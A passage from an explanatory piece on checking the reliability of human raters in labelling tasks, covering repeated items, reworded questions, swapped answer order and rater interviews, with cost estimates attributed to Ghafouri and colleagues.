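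|---|---|---|
| Show the same item again | Careless or unstable answers | Any steady bias |
| Reword the item | Judgements that depend on wording | Biases that stay the same under both wordings |
| Swap the order of two answers | A habit of picking the first or last | Biases towards features of the answers, such as length |
| Compare groups and interview raters | Different readings of the criterion | A misreading that everyone shares |

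Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label task would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 20 other items between repeats and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, who would give the same answer on about 10 of 20 repeats, compared with 19 for a reliable rater. Distinguishing the reliable rater from one who gives the same answer 86% of the time, or on about 17 of 20 repeats, would take more.

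Rewording a question needs no extra labels if different raters see different versions, but writing versions that mean the same thing takes care. Different answers to "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" wouldn't reveal a bias, because the second question also covers completeness. Comparing groups properly and interviewing raters cost much more. Ghafouri and colleagues include both in a package that adds at least 50% to the cost of labelling.

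If raters tend to pick the first answer they see, randomising the order can reveal this habit and remove most of its harm. Each answer then appears first half the time, so the habit adds random noise to the ratings instead of favouring one answer.
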